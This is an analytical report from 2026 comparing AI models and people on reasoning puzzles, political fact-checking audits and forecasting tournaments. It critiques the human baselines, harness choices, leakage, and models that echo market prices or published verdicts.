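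5. If such users are to take the number at face value, it should be multicalibrated with respect to their confidence. The truth rate in each cell of the same table should equal the model's stated confidence.
6. If the aim is to beat the model and not just the unaided user, the user must add information. Among claims to which the model gave the same confidence, the user's judgements should do better than the same judgements shuffled at random.
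7. Whichever of these conditions the user relies on should hold again on later questions, and for other users, that played no part in adjusting the model.

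## Tests of models alone against people on reasoning and fact-checking

How much a user can gain by deferring to a model depends first on how much more accurate the model is than the user. On some reasoning puzzles, the best model of 2026 does better than the average person who took the same kind of test. The evidence on checking claims in the news is weaker, partly because the main study compares models with professional fact-checkers' verdicts and has no scores for ordinary readers.

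### Puzzles designed to be easy for people

The ARC Prize Foundation builds its ARC-AGI tests from puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for models. When it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the foundation reported an average score of 60% for its human panel (ARC Prize, 2025). OpenAI's o3-preview, the best model in the launch table, scored an estimated 4%, and models that answered without extended reasoning scored 0%. Both people and models had two attempts at each puzzle. The human testers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

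Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test items they attempted in the final set. The average was 62% for all the items tried out before the selection, and 75% when the results were aggregated by puzzle. A model that scored 70% would be above the first two averages and below the third. The definition of an attempt also matters. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds, so a tester who skipped a hard puzzle after six seconds counted as having failed it.

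*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models have since overtaken the human average, but notes that the human testers were not a representative sample.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a series of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players must infer both the rules and the goal from what happens after each move. The score rewards efficiency as well as success (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The designers had about ten members of the public play each game and, for each level, took the median number of moves among those who completed it. To score a model on a level, they divide that median by the model's number of moves and square the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

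On the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the public site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the reasoning effort setting ARC Prize labels "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness.

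ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems at least as fair, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a move ago. It is also closer to what users get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that ChatGPT retains reasoning and condenses long conversations in the same way. These two settings raised the score of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, used a different criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting general-purpose settings that any developer can use and rejecting harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

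Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what the average person achieves, because the human median for each level excludes people who failed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the scale used for models. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure, since it was explaining a low score of its own, but the completion rate makes 48% plausible.

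The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and models, so Astra's 62.7% probably already exceeds what the average tester would score on them. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a model can beat the average person at working out unfamiliar rules. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. Most disputed claims are harder to settle because they have no equivalent of a game's final screen to confirm the right answer.

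### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on problems that look familiar but are not. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solution is that Monday is three days after Friday.

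| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

Overall, the models and the people scored about the same, but they did well on opposite halves of the test. The models' wrong answers to altered riddles nearly always came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, getting 91% across both versions.

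Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models remembered the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

The conditions were not quite equal. Fascendini and colleagues dropped eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite, which favours the models on the original riddles. But the models ran without extended reasoning, while the people had no time limit, so the 50.7% may understate how well the same models would do with extended reasoning. The people answered six riddles each for course credit or $10, and they came from Princeton University's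 participant pool, which is hardly a sample of average adults.

For AI assistance, the pattern of errors matters more than the near-tie, because people and models that fail on different questions can correct each other. A user who could tell altered riddles from originals would do well to trust her own answers on the altered ones and the model's on the originals. But to tell them apart, she would have to notice the changed word, which the models failed to do.

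Older comparisons used standard psychological tests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) covers models up to the generation of GPT-4o. The models generally did better than people on tasks that measure cognitive biases, but worse on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. The more advanced models also showed a stronger preference for deliberate thinking, as measured by questionnaires about thinking style and the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. A model's answers about how it thinks are weak evidence of how often it is right. The cognitive reflection test is widely reproduced online, so a good score may reflect memory, as with the original riddles.

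### How the human figure can mislead

Reports on such tests often give both the average human score and the share of tasks that at least two people solved. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies between distant subjects, takes the second measure from ARC-AGI-2 and reports both.

| Test | Average person | Tasks that at least two people solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% |
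| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of plays | 100% |
| ARCANA | 69% | 96% |

The figures in the right-hand column depend on how many people try each task. Suppose that every person has a 30% chance of solving any given task. If ten people try it, at least two will succeed 85% of the time. If only two try it, both will succeed 9% of the time. The same people could thus appear to solve 9% or 85% of the test. ARCANA includes the eight tasks out of 200 that fewer than two people solved, whereas ARC-AGI-2 excludes such tasks. Some of the eight depend on knowledge that only a few participants had, such as Kepler's second law.

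A small sample can also give a misleading average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the human figures for the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. The LessWrong post cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which were if anything easier. A model that scored 80% would have done worse than the two testers but better than the average crowd-worker. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to ten online workers, with three attempts each, and found that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. It presents this as evidence of what human intelligence can do in principle, which the average score does not contradict.

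Time and pay affect the result too. ARC-AGI-3 testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each, although the designers allowed for games that take up to 20 minutes. Testers received $115 to $130 for turning up and only $5 for each game they finished. Some who gave up might have succeeded with more time or a larger reward, so these averages probably understate what people are capable of. They may still be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult a model, because few people spend unlimited time on a question. A study of what people can do at their best would need a different baseline.

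Test items also leak. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions on ARC-AGI-1 disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so competitors could use the scores to tune their systems. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation keeps one set fully private, but it sends the set used for its public leaderboard through companies' servers whenever it tests their commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage.

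### Models against PolitiFact

Unlike solving a puzzle, checking a fact usually requires evidence from outside the question. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The main comparison uses 6,137 claims. Each model was given the claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose either one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or "Not Enough Information".

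DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often PolitiFact agreed when the model gave that rating and how often the model gave that rating when PolitiFact did. Macro F1 is the average of the six F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among six equally common ratings would give about 0.17. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, calls this measure "accuracy", but a macro F1 of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the answers were right.

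Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. These scores are poor for models whose training data very likely included many of the articles, since PolitiFact publishes them openly. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard counterparts.

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the gains differed greatly by company. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, from about 0.27 to about 0.77, and the score of its smaller version by 0.35. Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a web page. Nearly half of the answers from OpenAI's search models linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim, so much of the gain from search may have come from finding the published answer.

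The same problem affects the study's most striking result. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When models received six summaries per claim, the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim was included 98% of the time, so the model only had to recognise it and copy the rating.

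DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment cannot establish this, because the information the models received included the answer. A better test would supply the evidence PolitiFact's reporters gathered but leave out their rating and conclusion. The results do show that a model can reliably find and repeat an existing fact-check in a curated database. This is useful for old claims that keep coming back, but it doesn't show much about how models handle claims that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news separately, and they expect models to do worse on it. All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may search better.

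The study did not ask lay people to rate the claims. An average reader without a search engine might also score about 0.3, so the result doesn't show that people should rely on their own judgment instead. DeVerna and colleagues cite one comparison between models and a crowd, by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues (2025), which used 228 PolitiFact claims. The models tested, which included Llama 2 and Mixtral, had macro F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.48. They are so far behind current systems that even if the crowd beat them, that would not show whether people or models are more accurate now.

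### What counts as a correct verdict

An ARC puzzle has one right grid, but in the PolitiFact study "correct" means that the model chose the same rating as PolitiFact's staff. For example, PolitiFact gave its second-lowest rating, "False", to the claim that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and its lowest, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". A model that swapped these ratings would get both wrong, even though it correctly told the user that neither claim was true.

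Macro F1 also penalises calling a "Mostly True" claim "True" as heavily as calling it "Pants on Fire". The choice of scale can therefore change how well the models appear to perform. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the ratings were reduced to true and false. On the full scale, it got only 10% of the "True" claims and 47% of the "Mostly True" ones right. A user deciding whether to repeat a claim may need only the true-or-false rating.

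Professional fact-checkers would sometimes disagree on the fine scale. If a second team matched PolitiFact's rating on 80% of claims, a model that also matched 80% would be as good as a professional by this standard, and a model that matched 95% would mostly have learned PolitiFact's habits. DeVerna and colleagues do not estimate how often professionals agree, so we don't know how high a model could score before further gains stopped reflecting better fact-checking.

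The answer key also comes from PolitiFact, which some people see as having a political position. DeVerna and colleagues found that the search models cited mostly credible outlets whose audiences on Twitter leaned Democratic. PolitiFact is one of those outlets, but the pattern persisted when they excluded it. They could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search systems or a correlation between accuracy and politics among the available sources. A user who distrusts PolitiFact has no reason to accept agreement with it as a measure of truth. A key based on facts that both sides accept, such as official counts, would be stronger but would cover only some political claims.

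### Audits of chatbots on false claims

Fact-checking organisations have run their own tests on newer chatbots. In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact began asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask, then put it to the chatbots shortly before the article came out and again afterwards. Over five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. In one, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

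Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked the five models, so we cannot calculate an error rate. The 39 entries in its list also undercount the wrong answers, because the list often groups several models' mistakes about the same picture into one entry. The claims were unusually hard because they were recent, they had misled enough people to deserve an article, and Full Fact had not yet published its corrections. About four in five of the listed errors concerned images or video.

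OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the developer API and so had not tested ChatGPT as ordinary users experience it. It added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This second objection is serious because the test consisted largely of pictures, and a model that cannot open a link has to guess from the surrounding text. But users paste such links too, and a model that cannot see a picture should say so instead of calling it real.

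Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims on Gemini's website, the site consistently debunked them. By then Full Fact had published its articles, and several chatbots had cited them in correcting their answers. The retest therefore doesn't show how Gemini's website would have answered on the first day. Corrections didn't always last. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, after Full Fact's article, but then denied that he was the mayor.

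NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims about topics in the news that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard chose claims that it considered provably false, and with only ten of them, a single claim can shift a chatbot's result by ten percentage points.

Both auditors have a stake in the outcome. Full Fact's work would be less needed if chatbots could do it, and the charity is developing its own benchmark for them. NewsGuard sells ratings of how reliable news sites are. These interests don't invalidate the errors they found, which readers can often verify, but they are a reason to want the full list of questions, including those that every chatbot answered correctly.

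Another limitation of NewsGuard's test is that it contains only false claims. A chatbot that called every claim false would make no errors on it, but would be useless to someone who wants to know which stories to believe. To measure how well a chatbot tells true claims from false ones, an audit also has to include true claims that look just as doubtful.

### How often leading models disagree

Disagreement between two models sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, which can be calculated without an answer key. If they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 38% of the questions, their error rates must average at least 19%. The 38% figure comes from an independent study by Yang and Wang (2026), who compared leading models of similar accuracy on two sets of demanding exam questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that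 the models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the items. The choice of model therefore changes the answer to many questions, even when overall scores are similar.

*Beyond Benchmarks* examines 997 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. Lenz produced the study and benefits if people conclude that one chatbot is not enough, so its figures need more caution. Five models with web search, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, rated each claim on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". They were unanimous on 37% of the claims. On another 40%, the widest gap between ratings was one step, such as between "True" and "Mostly True". The gap was at least two steps on the remaining 23%, which included 34 claims that one model rated "True" and another rated "False".

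The models failed to agree on 63% of the claims, but many of these disagreements were differences of nuance. The models also had no option to abstain, so some conflicting verdicts may reflect uncertainty.

The study has no answer key, but its counts imply that the five models chose exactly the right verdict at most about 77% of the time on average. They would reach that limit if the right verdict on every claim was the one most of them chose, and no other key would give a higher average. Yet the models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of their answers.

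## Forecasting tournaments between models and people

A model that forecasts an event cannot look up the answer, because the event hasn't happened yet. That removes the main weakness of the PolitiFact study, in which models with web search could find the published verdict. The correct answer is also less open to dispute. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March, and a regulator's records can settle that. Forecasters answer in probabilities, so a rule such as the Brier score can assess their calibration and discrimination together.

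To avoid waiting for events, researchers sometimes test models on past ones and try to withhold later information. But the outcome may be in a model's training data, or a search may return an article written afterwards. Questions about future events avoid the risk of contaminated training data, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes in its description of ForecastBench. Live forecasting has other weaknesses. Luck affects individual outcomes, so a fair comparison needs many questions, and a model can copy somebody else's forecast.

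### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two kinds of question, which count equally in the overall score. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. For example, one asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

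The institute has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models as they come, without search or other tools. On the tournament leaderboard, models can use any aid and also receive the platform's own probability for each market question, which is usually about ten days old when the forecast is due. This probability is usually called the "market price", even though some of the platforms don't use money.

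The human figures come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters and a group from the general public answered one set of questions. The institute uses each group's median forecast. Today's models have answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores can't be compared with the human scores.

The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, this is the squared error of the market price. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to an event that the market puts at 60%, another gives 97% to an event that the market puts at 95%, and both events happen. The forecasters' squared errors are 0.09 and about 0.001, and the market's are 0.16 and 0.0025. Subtracting the market's errors gives scores of −0.07 and about −0.002, which puts the first forecaster ahead, even though the second had a much lower squared error. The institute then adds a constant so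 that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates how hard each question is and how accurate each forecaster is. It compares a new model with the superforecasters through older models that answered some of the same questions as each. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them was entirely an extrapolation.

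### From the public median to the superforecasters

In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on the leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd. This matters for ordinary users because a model that beats a group's median probably forecasts better than most people in the group would alone.

The superforecasters still led at that point, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. GPT-4, released two years earlier, had scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues projected from a linear trend that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

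The institute then opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two outside systems tied for second place in January 2026, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which used search to make eight forecasts per question and averaged them. The other, from the company Cassi, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news on each and combines forecasts from several models.

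AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that Cassi's latest system was the best on the tournament leaderboard and the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The word "parity" rests on a statistical test of whether each system is as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The test found no clear difference, but this doesn't show that there is none, since a test with little data can also return a high p-value.

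The institute cautions that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that they support parity better than an AI lead. It also argues that market questions test human-like skill better than dataset questions do, because they often require judgement about a one-off event, whereas dataset questions reward looking up data and past frequencies.

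### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by having people and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same new questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournaments include a panel of ten Pros, forecasters with strong records on the site. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It also selected a team of ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

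Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. For example, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving the outcome 50% and the Pros giving it 61%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to 50% and 50.6%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant |
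|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% interval for spring 2026, −4.87 to 2.37, is compatible with a modest lead for the Pros or a smaller one for the bots, but not with a gap like that of Q2 2025, when the interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' remaining lead in the latest round was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.935), as was the bot team's improvement since spring.

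Individual Pros seem to do better than this. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot. In summer, only four did, although Pros still took six of the top ten places. The rankings add up points over all questions, so missing some can lower a bot's rank. The best bot in spring, GreeneiBot2, answered 94 of the 99 questions and averaged 20.49 points per question, almost the same as the 20.57 of the Pro ranked just above it. Another bot averaged 23.16, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 questions and finished 15th. The margins of error for individuals are around six points or more, which is why Metaculus trusts the team result more.

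Pooling forecasts also helped the bots, up to a point. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because their medians included more forecasts from weaker bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A user who consults several systems would therefore do better to choose a few good ones.

Most of these bots are specialised systems that search several sources and combine many model outputs. Metaculus also enters ordinary models with a single prompt and a news summary. One of these won outright in Q1 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. The bots' near-parity with the Pros therefore does not yet show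 that the chatbots most people use can forecast that well.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

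The Cup gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, so it rewards frequent updating. A bot can reread the news every day on every question, which few people will do for a share of a $5,000 prize. Frequent updating is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts, but a person might judge the same evidence equally well. The people who entered were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent AI successes in such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had an interest in presenting them as more than that.

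### A human baseline from July 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, rejects the claim that AI models forecast as well as superforecasters. It has a clear commercial interest in doing so. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But most of Good Judgment's objections can be checked against published data.

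Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with a human baseline fixed in July 2024. People may have improved since then too, partly because forecasters now use AI for research. The older baseline could even be better for comparing models alone with people alone, since those people had no help from today's models. It is less suitable for judging what Good Judgment sells now.

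The small size of the human sample is a bigger problem. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculates that their Brier score on these questions was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on other questions. The difference between the two advantages is less than 0.005, far smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure alone. More AI forecasts would not reduce that uncertainty. If results keep varying as much as they have, reducing the human figure's margin of error to 0.005 would take superforecaster predictions on about 650 resolved market questions.

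Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get questions on which it is easier or harder to beat the market. Forecasters generally do best against the market when its price is near 50%. But correcting for the mix of prices changed the superforecasters' advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this bias appears negligible.

Good Judgment further objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It reports that teams consistently outperformed individuals in the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts provides some of the benefit of combining many views, but none of the benefit of discussion. ForecastBench therefore can't show whether an AI would match a team of superforecasters that debates a question and revises its answer for weeks. The Metaculus comparison can't show this either, because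 it combines the Pros' forecasts by formula.

Good Judgment is also right that many of the questions do little to separate good forecasters from very good ones. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus. When almost everyone gives 97% and is right, their scores hardly differ, and a finding of "no significant difference" becomes more likely. The company's own examples are less persuasive. It complains that whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup is a dataset question, because a sports database can settle it. But a question can be hard to forecast even if official records will settle it, as with elections. The more serious complaint is that the benchmark lacks the kind of question the company's clients ask, about new risks and political situations on which data are sparse.

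Some superforecasters raised another problem in an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who warned that with enough AI entries, an AI would eventually beat the human score by chance. The leaderboard's top position is more vulnerable to this than the Metaculus bot team's result, because Metaculus picked the team's members by their performance on separate questions.

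In July 2026, Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was a fair description of the tournaments up to Q2 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which reports the spring result, was not published until 2 September. In its own client work, Good Judgment has not found models equal to superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small.

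The company has since compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, with no AI system taking part. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 0.086 on the day before the election, against 0.101 for the market. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, and a Republican win there would have widened the gap. But about 40% of the gap comes from Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. Results in different states also tend to go the same way on the same night, so the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

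A new round with superforecasters would address the oldest of these objections. The Forecasting Research Institute announced one for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a single probability. As of early December, it appears to have published no results. Good Judgment expects the new human figures to go out of date like the old ones unless the contest is continuous. It proposes an open competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions decision-makers choose.

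### How much of the score comes from the market price

A system that repeats the market price will score well on market questions without any forecasting skill. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. They concluded that its market score was a poor measure of its underlying ability.

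The best recent systems also use market prices. Cassi's late-2025 system compared its forecast with the market price, and if the two differed a lot, a model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. According to Bastani and colleagues, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead at the time.

Dominus proposes to judge each system by how much it improves on the price. The figures below use the Brier Index, which ForecastBench has used to report results since March 2026. The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

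| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own model runs, price withheld | 51.5 |
| The same runs, price shown | 68.1 |
| The price shown, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own runs did about 16 points better when they could see the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. The 51.5 is a median over 30 runs without search or news, so it doesn't show how well a current system with search would do if it had to ignore prices. It does show that most of these models' performance on market questions came from the price.

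Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high rank on much the same data.

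The test compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were given, since an entry could improve on that price and still fail. The newer price is still a fair standard for a system with web access, which could have looked it up. Even against the price in the prompt, three in four of the 273 entries on the leaderboard added nothing.

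The human forecasters also saw the market price with all 90 of their market questions, and some wrote that they relied on it. Copying the price therefore doesn't explain why Cassi's system scored as well as they did. The shared price does limit what the tie means, because both appear to have added a little to a price that was already good. For a question with an active market, a user may gain little from asking an AI instead of checking the price.

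The Financial Times ran another test, summarised by Good Judgment, on decisions by the US central bank. An AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and it cited market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. Superforecasters did better, and in September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market put it in the low 90s. The test covers few events because there are only eight scheduled decisions a year. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the squared error by just 0.0064 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.15 when it doesn't.

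Trading profits would be stronger evidence, because a trader can make money consistently only by forecasting more accurately than the market price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) accepts founders' reports of large gains. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there grew by 6% between June and September. But people who lose money with an AI seldom publicise it, and the Preseen developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Without a count of everyone who tried, we cannot tell how much of that return was luck.

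Bots in the Metaculus tournaments have less opportunity to copy existing forecasts. The organisers write the questions themselves, so fewer have a market price elsewhere, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The narrow gap between bots and Pros is therefore better evidence that AI systems can research and judge a question themselves.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

The questions in all of these contests are about events that will soon be settled. After talks with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026, Astral Codex Ten lists several kinds of question on which nobody has shown that AI systems match the best people. One is the conditional question, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Around late 2025, the institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions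 than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but would not guess how AIs compared with an average smart person. They are preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help someone decide what to do. A bad economy could both help the Democrats win and continue after the election. A forecaster would then be right to expect a worse economy if they win, even though their winning would not have caused it. History can't be rerun with the other result, so a causal forecast can't be scored. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure the effect of the change. Skill in the game may not carry over to real policy.

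According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, including in summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard the misses as one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly doesn't work in this field. If people and models share the error, averaging their forecasts can't correct it.

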